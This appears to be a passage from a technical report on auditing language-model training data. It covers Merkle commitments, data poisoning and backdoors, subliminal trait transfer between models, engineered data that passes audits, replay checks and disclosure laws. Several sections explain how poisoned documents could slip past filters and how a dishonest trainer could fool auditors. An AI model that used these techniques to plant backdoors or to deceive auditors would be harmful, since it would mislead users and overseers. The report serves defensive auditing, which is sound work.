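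Hashes don't reveal poison that was already in the data when the maintainers collected it. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which many developers use for training. Moderators usually remove vandalism quickly, but a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Everyone who downloads the snapshot then gets the same poisoned files with the same valid hashes. Carlini and colleagues estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia had no other defences, though it does limit how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts.

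They propose that Wikipedia's staff hold back each snapshot and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. On the English Wikipedia, waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. A Trainer could do something similar with other moderated sites by hashing the raw pages on arrival, waiting a few weeks, and dropping any page that the site had since corrected or removed. Waiting wouldn't help with subtle changes that moderators never notice.

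### Filtering and reading the data

Developers filter pretraining data with programs because there is too much of it for people to read. Suppose a filter in the example run catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It would flag about a million documents, including 225 of the 250 poisoned ones. The Trainer could discard all the flagged documents and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. The remaining 25 poisoned documents would probably be too few for the gibberish backdoor, which failed even with 100 documents in the tests by Souly and colleagues.

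An attacker who expected this filter could plant 2,500 documents so that about 250 got through. An attacker who could test drafts against the filter might not lose any documents. Filters also work best on text that looks wrong. A document that teaches a model to produce gibberish is easy to spot, but one that uses an ordinary file path as its trigger may look much like other technical text.

People could read a random sample as an additional check, but finding rare poison this way takes an enormous amount of reading. By the formula for random samples, 1 − (1 − p)^k, a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents requires the Verifier to read about 1.19% of the corpus, or about 12 million documents:

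| Poisoned documents in one billion | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 250 | 11.9 million |
| 2,500 | 1.2 million |
| 1 million | 3,000 |

A document of 2,000 tokens has about 1,500 words and takes roughly six minutes to read. Reading 12 million of them would take 600 people a year. Reading 3,000 would take one person about two months, so random inspection is practical against an attack that needs a million documents, such as the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. These sample sizes assume that readers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only one in ten, they have to read about ten times as many documents.

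Accurate source labels would reduce the work considerably. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from one supplier, who delivered 10,000 documents. Reading 118 of that supplier's documents would give a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. The Verifier doesn't know which supplier to suspect, but if there were 1,000 suppliers, it could read 118 documents from each, or 118,000 in all, which is 1% of the reading needed to sample the whole corpus. But an outsider could spread the poisoned documents over hundreds of websites, and an insider could attach false labels.

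### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

Some data can change a model's behaviour even though a careful reader would find nothing wrong with it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment, which works as follows:

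1. The researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as pandas.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that isn't a correctly formatted list of numbers. In the original experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), it removed 23–38% of the data.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
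5. They fine-tune a control student on numbers from a model that had no such instruction, and ask both students to name their favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that the student often picked up the teacher's preference from the numbers alone. They also found that students could pick up traits from computer code and written reasoning, and that they could pick up misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences.

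van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect, but found that it varied greatly. It was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the teacher's instruction was to love Donald Trump, the student named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Some animals went the other way, with the student naming the teacher's favourite less often than the control did. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect, and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none.

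A filter would have trouble finding the signal in individual answers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's lists from the control lists, and it did barely better than guessing: given one list of each kind, it would rank the pair correctly 53% of the time. A more powerful classifier might do better, and large collections of text may reveal more than single examples. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then made artificial lists with the same frequencies but no other pattern. In small Pythia models, these lists passed on 40–92% of the preference that the teacher's own lists did, and in OLMo models 5–36%. A Verifier that had a clean copy of the teacher might therefore detect some biased teachers by comparing the word or number frequencies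 of the two.

Ordinary prose can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a favourite animal paraphrased text, and filters checked that the paraphrases were faithful. Student models trained on the paraphrases still acquired the preference. When the favourite was dolphins, the rate at which students named them rose by 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and by 18.1 points with text that contradicted the preference. A developer who has a model rewrite clean web pages for training could therefore pass on some of that model's traits without changing what the pages mean.

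*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors can pass from teacher to student, as well as trivial traits like a favourite animal. In one experiment, a teacher that had learned to count letters in words answered 11,000 unrelated instructions, and a student trained on those answers became better at counting letters.

Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from a different model family scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction, for three animals. But Tang and colleagues found some transfer between different families. They ran thousands of experiments with many training settings and counted how often a student favoured the animal more than any control student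 did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo, it happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. A small study could easily miss an effect this weak and irregular. The models had at most about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is uncertain.

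The explanation is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. But Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained all of a small model's weights.

These experiments show why a record of synthetic text needs the instructions given to the model that wrote it, as well as a hash of that model's weights. The teacher model that preferred pandas had the weights of an ordinary model, and its preference came entirely from its instruction. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests that tracking where text came from and testing the model that wrote it may work where filtering fails, but doesn't show that they do.

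Testing a model that writes synthetic text may not reveal what it will pass on to a model trained on that text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a trait in the first model, the teacher, can appear as a related trait in the second, the student. A teacher with one favourite colour may shift the student towards another, so a test for the original colour could miss the change. Tang and colleagues found that the strength of a teacher's preference didn't fully determine how much of it reached the student. When they wrote the teacher's training documents in the first person, its preference became stronger but less of it reached the student. They conclude that understanding what a teacher passes on requires examining its training data as well as its behaviour. A Trainer who uses synthetic text would therefore need the lineage record of the model that wrote it, which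 another company may refuse to share.

In some forms of distillation, the teacher model generates none of the training text. Tang and colleagues had the student continue ordinary web text while the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next word. The teacher's preferences passed to the student more consistently this way than through the number lists, and a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A Merkle tree of the texts would contain nothing generated by the teacher, so the record has to list the teacher too.

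Some evidence about longer chains of models is reassuring. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed seven traits through successive generations of student models and found that the traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

### Honest training on engineered data

A dishonest Trainer can also use accurately recorded data to deceive an auditor. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) examines audits in which a company proves that its model is accurate or fair without revealing the model or its training data. If the company knows the audit questions in advance, it can design training data so that the model gives the right answers to those questions and behaves differently everywhere else. A proof of training would still be valid, because the company did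 run the stated program on the committed data.

The main experiments used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and public datasets on subjects such as income and credit. The audits usually used 1,000 examples. In one test, the model scored over 99% on the audit and below 30% on new examples from the same population. An insurer could use such a model to reject valid claims after passing an accuracy audit. Other models appeared almost perfectly fair in the audit but then treated two groups almost as differently as possible. Preliminary tests suggest that variations of the attack work on neural networks, but these results don't show how well it would work on a large language model.

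Checking the general statistics of the training data doesn't reliably expose the attack. The company can add extra copies of the audit examples until the training data resembles the audit data, and the forged datasets regularly passed two standard statistical tests. An auditor allowed to search the data would find the audit examples, but these schemes are meant to keep the data secret, and a company might also replace exact copies with close variants.

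The study examined nine published audit schemes and found that three were vulnerable as designed. Another three didn't describe the procedure in enough detail to tell, but they would be vulnerable if the audit data were public, which their descriptions allow. The cryptography in all six was sound, but it proved a claim about one fixed set of examples, while the auditor wanted to know how the model would behave in general.

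The proposed remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws new examples, which must be independent of the model and its training data. The company then proves how the committed model performs on them. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 examples, and passes the model if it gets at most 7% of them wrong. The chance of failing a model whose true error rate is 5% or less is then below 0.1%, as is the chance of passing one whose true rate is above 9%. The auditor can't reuse the examples for a later model if the company has learned what they were.

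Fresh examples protect against a model that performs badly in general, but they are a poor test for backdoors. If a trigger appears in one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even if it did, one bad answer would hardly affect the error rate.

The remedy also doesn't carry over easily to privacy audits. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the model. A company can undermine it by listing the same person's record many times, while still proving that it added the prescribed noise. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* suggests that each person could sign their own record, and the company could prove that every record has a different person's signature. This would prevent duplication, but the study leaves open how to do it efficiently and whether it would stop other kinds of engineered data.

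### Using the record after an incident

A record that fails to prevent an attack can still help people investigate it. Forethought suggests that a company save its training data to guide audits of the finished model, and investigators could search the same archive after an attack. If users of the example model discover a phrase that makes it produce gibberish, the Trainer can search all 8 terabytes for that phrase, which would take one processor core a little over two hours at the same assumed speed of 1 gigabyte a second. The source labels would show where the matching documents came from, and the Trainer could then examine everything else from the same sources. Checking the archive against the published root would confirm that nobody had altered it since the root was published.

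The search requires the documents themselves, because nobody can search a hash for a phrase. Carlini and colleagues had a similar problem when they looked for signs that somebody had already carried out their attack with expired domains. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. For Conceptual Captions, they had the original images, and comparing how the images looked turned up one suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. Comparing hashes turned up two more, but the original owners still held those domains and had only re-encoded the images.

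Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original images, only numerical summaries of them. By the later of two checks, 183 million images had changed across 4.2 million domains. The team could examine only a few thousand of those domains and found nothing malicious. Their work is good evidence that keeping the originals makes a search for attacks far more conclusive. It doesn't show that investigators could trace a real attack to its source, because the team found no attack.

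A search is also harder if the Trainer doesn't know what to look for. With a subliminal trait, the text may contain no suspicious phrase. The Trainer would then have to group the data by the model that wrote it and test each of those models, which is possible only if the record identifies them.

Once the Trainer has found the suspect data, it can retrain the model without it. How much training it must repeat depends on when the model first trained on that data, which the record shows. If all the suspect documents came after step 450,000 of the example run, the Trainer could restart from the last checkpoint before them and repeat only the final 10% of pretraining and then the later stages. But if 250 documents were scattered at random, the first would typically appear at around step 2,000, so the Trainer would have to repeat almost the whole run. Removing poison from the fine-tuning set would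 take much less compute, because the pretrained weights would still be usable.

Controlled experiments support the idea that retraining works when the Trainer removes enough of the poison. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in their models but 100 did not. Tang and colleagues removed the statements of preference from a growing share of their teacher's training documents and trained new teachers and students each time. The students' preference shrank steadily and became negligible once all the statements were gone. In both experiments the researchers had planted the harmful text and knew where it was. After a real incident, the Trainer would have to find the poisoned documents first, and would train the new model on any it missed.

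## A worked audit of one training run

Suppose a bank wants to use the model from the example run, but only if an outside Verifier signs a statement about the model's training data. The Trainer registered its Merkle root with an independent log on 1 March and began pretraining the next day. It also kept a lineage record. A replay program like the one Liu and Sharma built ran alongside the training program and repeated a random 1% of the steps.

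The Verifier has to agree on this arrangement before the run starts. A Verifier who arrives afterwards has only the checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps, because saving the weights after each of the 500,000 steps would take 7 petabytes. That Verifier can replay only whole segments between checkpoints. Replaying five of the 500 segments covers the same 1% of the run, but a Trainer who put 250 altered steps into a single segment would have only a 1% chance of being caught, compared with about 92% if the replay happened during the run.

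### The requests, in order

| Request | Evidence the Trainer supplies | Finding that stops the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The claim and its date | The exact claim, the root, the number of documents and the log's receipt | The Trainer registered the root after training began, or registered two roots for one run |
| 2. The lineage record | Signed records for every route into the weights | A route has no entry |
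| 3. The committed files | All 8 terabytes of text, the salts and the encoding rules | The rebuilt root differs |
| 4. Data preparation | Raw pages, filters, deduplication program and vocabulary | Rerunning the programs gives different batches |
| 5. The initial weights | The seed and the program that generated them | The regenerated weights differ |
| 6. Pretraining | The loader's log and the replay program's records | A batch has the wrong hash, two records don't join up, or a replay fails |
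| 7. Later stages | Fine-tuning examples, labels, model responses, graders and scores | A replay ends at different weights |
| 8. Evidence from outside the record | Storage logs, network logs and chip use | The machines opened a file or ran a training job that the record omits |
| 9. Content | A random sample of documents and examples | The sample contains poison, or the Trainer won't reveal a selected item |
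| 10. The model in use | The weights that the bank will receive | Their hash differs from that of the audited weights |

The early requests come first because a failure there, such as a root registered after training, could make the later work pointless.

The Verifier relies on a 1% sample for pretraining but can replay all of fine-tuning, because a million examples of 1,000 tokens come to a billion tokens, or 0.05% of the pretraining total. A complete replay checks every step, so it will catch any altered one, provided it reproduces the weights closely enough to make a swapped batch detectable.

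A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a program that changed the line endings when it copied the files. The Verifier should ask for an explanation and refuse to sign until the Trainer gives one that the Verifier can test.

Random samples need a stricter rule, because a Trainer could blame a technical fault and ask for a new draw. Karamuk and colleagues consider an owner who has 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and must reveal a random 100. The chance that the sample contains no bad item is 35% with one draw, but 88% if the owner can secretly make five draws and show only the best. In their protocol, the auditor fixes a name for the audit in advance, and the registration servers accept only one commitment under that name. The auditor gets the commitment directly from the servers, and any selected item that the owner fails to reveal counts against the owner. This works as long as at least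 one of the required servers is honest.

### Four test events

The table shows how likely each check is to expose each of four invented events, assuming that nobody has tampered with the loader or the replay program, that a replay always exposes an altered step, and that readers recognise every poisoned example they see.

| Event | Rebuilding the tree | Hashing each batch as training reads it | Replaying 1% of pretraining steps | Reading 11,900 fine-tuning examples |
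|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody changes one document after the Trainer publishes the root, and training reads the new version | Certain while the changed file is in storage, 0% after somebody restores the original | Certain | 1% | 0% |
| 250 undeclared documents enter over 250 steps | 0% | Certain | 91.9% | 0% |
| The same 250 documents enter in one step | 0% | Certain | 1% | 0% |
| The Trainer correctly records a fine-tuning set with 250 poisoned examples | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

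If the Verifier finds a changed document in storage, it still has to check whether the model was trained on the changed version. Someone may have altered the file after the only training step that used it, which would damage the archive but leave the weights unaffected. The Verifier can settle this from the loader's log if the log contains the hash of the batch that training read.

How undeclared documents can be detected depends on who inserted them. If an insider slips them into an honest company's run, the loader halts at the first altered batch. A dishonest Trainer can bypass the loader and record the hashes of clean batches, so the Verifier has to rely on replay. Replaying 3% of the steps instead of 1% would raise the chance of catching 250 altered steps from 91.9% to 99.95%. If all the documents were in one step, the chance would rise only from 1% to 3%. A token count could help only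 if the Trainer added the documents rather than replacing existing ones.

The Verifier shouldn't treat these checks as independent and multiply their chances of failure, because a Trainer who can bypass the loader may also be able to forge the replay records, and then both checks fail.

The poisoned fine-tuning set passes every check on the record and the training because the record is true, so somebody has to read the examples to find the poisoned ones. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250 poisoned examples, the Verifier needs a random sample of about 11,900. Reading that sample would take one person about four months, while doing the same for the pretraining corpus would take 600 people a year.

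### Three statements an auditor can sign

What the Verifier can sign depends on which checks it completed. If it only rebuilt the tree, it can make a statement about the files:

The Trainer registered root R for one billion documents on 1 March. On 20 September, we hashed the files it gave us and obtained the same root, so the committed files are unchanged.

To check this statement, the Verifier needs the log's receipt, all the files with their salts and encoding rules, and hashing software that the Trainer didn't write. The statement would still be true if the Trainer had never trained a model on those files.

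A statement about training also requires the step records, the initial weights and the hash of the final weights. For pretraining, it could read:

The recorded program, initial weights and data produced the weights with hash W, except for any altered steps our check missed. A run with k altered steps would pass the check with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one step, 8% for 250 and 0.004% for 1,000. We assume that the Trainer could not forge the replay program's records, and that a replay always exposes an altered step.

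The 8% is the chance that a run with 250 altered steps would pass, not the chance that this particular run was dishonest. Suppose Verifiers audit 10,000 runs, and 100 of them have 250 altered steps each. About eight of those 100 pass, along with the 9,900 honest runs, so fewer than one in a thousand of the runs that pass is dishonest. If Trainers had altered only one step in each of the 100 dishonest runs, about 99 would pass. Dishonest runs would then make up about 1% of those that passed, the same share as before the audit.

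The most demanding statement is about data that the record might have left out:

We examined every way we know of that data could have influenced the weights, listed in the annex. For each one, we compared the record with evidence from outside it and found no unrecorded data.

To support this, the Verifier needs everything required for the statement about training. It must also regenerate the initial weights or trace their origin, search the training code for embedded text, and obtain lineage records for reward models and for any model that wrote synthetic data. It must receive storage and network logs that haven't passed through the training team. Some of this evidence will have gaps. For example, an account of the company's chips could easily miss an undeclared job the size of the fine-tuning stage. A Verifier who can't close such a gap should name it as an exception or not sign this statement.

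All three statements would be true of the run with the poisoned fine-tuning set. Any finding about content therefore needs its own sentence, such as "We read 11,900 randomly chosen fine-tuning examples and recognised no poison."

The Trainer's marketing department might prefer something shorter:

> The Merkle root proves that the Trainer used only licensed documents free of poisoned data.

The root can't prove that the Trainer used the documents at all. "Only" would require evidence about every other route, "licensed" would require checking with the owners, and "free of poisoned data" would require a reliable way to recognise poison in a billion documents. If the Verifier had completed the first six requests, a defensible version would be:

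> The files match the root that the Trainer registered on 1 March. We found no sign in our replays that pretraining used other data, but the replays had a 99% chance of missing a single altered step. The Trainer recorded a licence for each document, but we did not check those licences with the owners. We did not search the documents for poison.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

The bank can write the whole audit into its contract, but members of the public can demand much less. In the EU, the AI Act entitles them to a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes its form. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment. Developers must name large public datasets, list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, and describe their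 other sources, including user data and synthetic data.

The summary is too coarse to reveal any of the four test events. For text, the developer ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The example run has 2 trillion tokens, so the Trainer could double its corpus and tick the same box. A public dataset counts as large only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data. If the whole corpus came from public datasets, a dataset of 30 million documents could go unnamed.

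The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and may declare gaps where they can't recover the information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the European Commission says the AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular works.

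California's AB 2013, now Civil Code section 3111, also requires a description. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" that covers twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal data, and when the developer first used them. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range. They must post a summary again before each new release or substantial modification.

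xAI, the developer of the Grok models, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging the law in court. It argues that the law compels it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague. On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's claims too general. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that an appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes legal experts' concern that a broad ruling on free speech could also threaten other disclosure laws, such as New York's RAISE Act.

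A salted root would reveal almost nothing about the data, so a law that required one instead of a summary would face a weaker trade-secret objection. The free-speech objection might still apply.

Security agencies recommend more, but don't require it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends hashing datasets, signing the originals and every revision, and keeping an append-only, signed database of changes. It advises developers to abort a training run and audit the database if the database fails its certificate check at the start of the run. The NSA wrote the guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

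The NSA also advises customers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's data or model is free from "known compromised data". The word "known" makes this a more careful claim than "free of poisoned data", but the customer still has to trust the supplier. According to the guidance, crawled web pages have no original, curated version that anyone could attach a hash to. The Trainer in the example run can hash its own copies when they arrive, but it has nothing trustworthy to compare them with.

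The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, and updated it in March 2026. The guidance points out that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication, and says that methods for tracking a dataset's whole history are still in development. It also suggests that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can rebuild it and compare checksums. For a language model, users would have to replay the entire training run with identical rounding.

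| Text | Force | Description | Hashes | Signatures | Evidence that the data produced the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU template | Binding | Yes | No | No | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Binding | Yes | No | No | No |
| NSA, CISA and partners | Advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggests models that users can rebuild |

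### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have posted the summaries that California requires, according to Mondaq. The summaries only describe the data, and no frontier developer appears to have published a Merkle root or similar record that an outsider could use to check them. An illustrator may learn a dataset's name and when it was collected, as Popular AI explains, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works where the illustrator could look for a particular drawing.

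Some open projects provide far better evidence. AI2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, and EleutherAI has done the same for Pythia. Anyone can search the text, and anyone with enough computing power can replay the training between two checkpoints. But neither project appears to have registered a Merkle root with an independent party before training. For any segment that nobody has replayed, users have to trust that the training program read the published files.

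Academic work offers few tested systems that a developer could adopt. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that many of them proposed architectures or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic production conditions.

### Keeping data and weights secret during an audit

The bank's Verifier needs the text, the checkpoints and the training code, all of which the Trainer may want to keep from competitors. The text may also contain personal data, or material that the Trainer isn't licensed to share.

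The Verifier could work in the Trainer's building, on a small cluster with no outside connection. The Trainer would bring in the files, and both sides would inspect the report before it left the room. Replaying 1% of pretraining takes about ten chip-days on the chip Shavit assumed, or a little over a day on a server with eight of them. The Verifier should supply the server, because a Trainer who controlled it could make any check pass. The server should use the same type of chip as the original run to keep rounding differences small. Afterwards, the Trainer could keep or destroy the disks. This arrangement gives the Verifier the most evidence but also exposes the most secrets to outsiders.

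With selective disclosure, the Trainer reveals only a random sample. In the protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, the servers that register the salted hashes never see the items the owner doesn't reveal. At 67 bytes or so per item, the commitment for a billion documents would take up about 67 gigabytes. Karamuk and colleagues call this size the main obstacle to larger datasets and propose a Merkle version as future work.

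Selective disclosure works well for checking content but is weaker for the other claims. A Trainer could register hashes for documents that it hasn't written yet, and would fail the audit only if the sample included one of them. The Verifier therefore can't confirm that all the committed files exist and are unchanged. It also can't replay training without the weights, so a claim about training would need zero-knowledge proofs, which nobody has demonstrated for pretraining at this scale.

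An internal audit reveals nothing to outsiders, because the developer's security team may already have access to the data and weights. The team can run every check in the table of requests, so an internal audit is a good defence against outsiders and most insiders. But the bank would have to trust the company's management, which could overrule the team or show it a false record.

An exercise with planted data could show how well an internal audit works. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise tests in which private security firms try to poison frontier models. In a harmless version, a firm could plant 250 marked documents by several routes without telling the audit team, then count how many the team found.

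The internal team can also register the roots and the hashes of its step records with an outside log during the run. If the bank or a court later asks for an independent audit, an outside Verifier can check that nobody has changed those files or records since.
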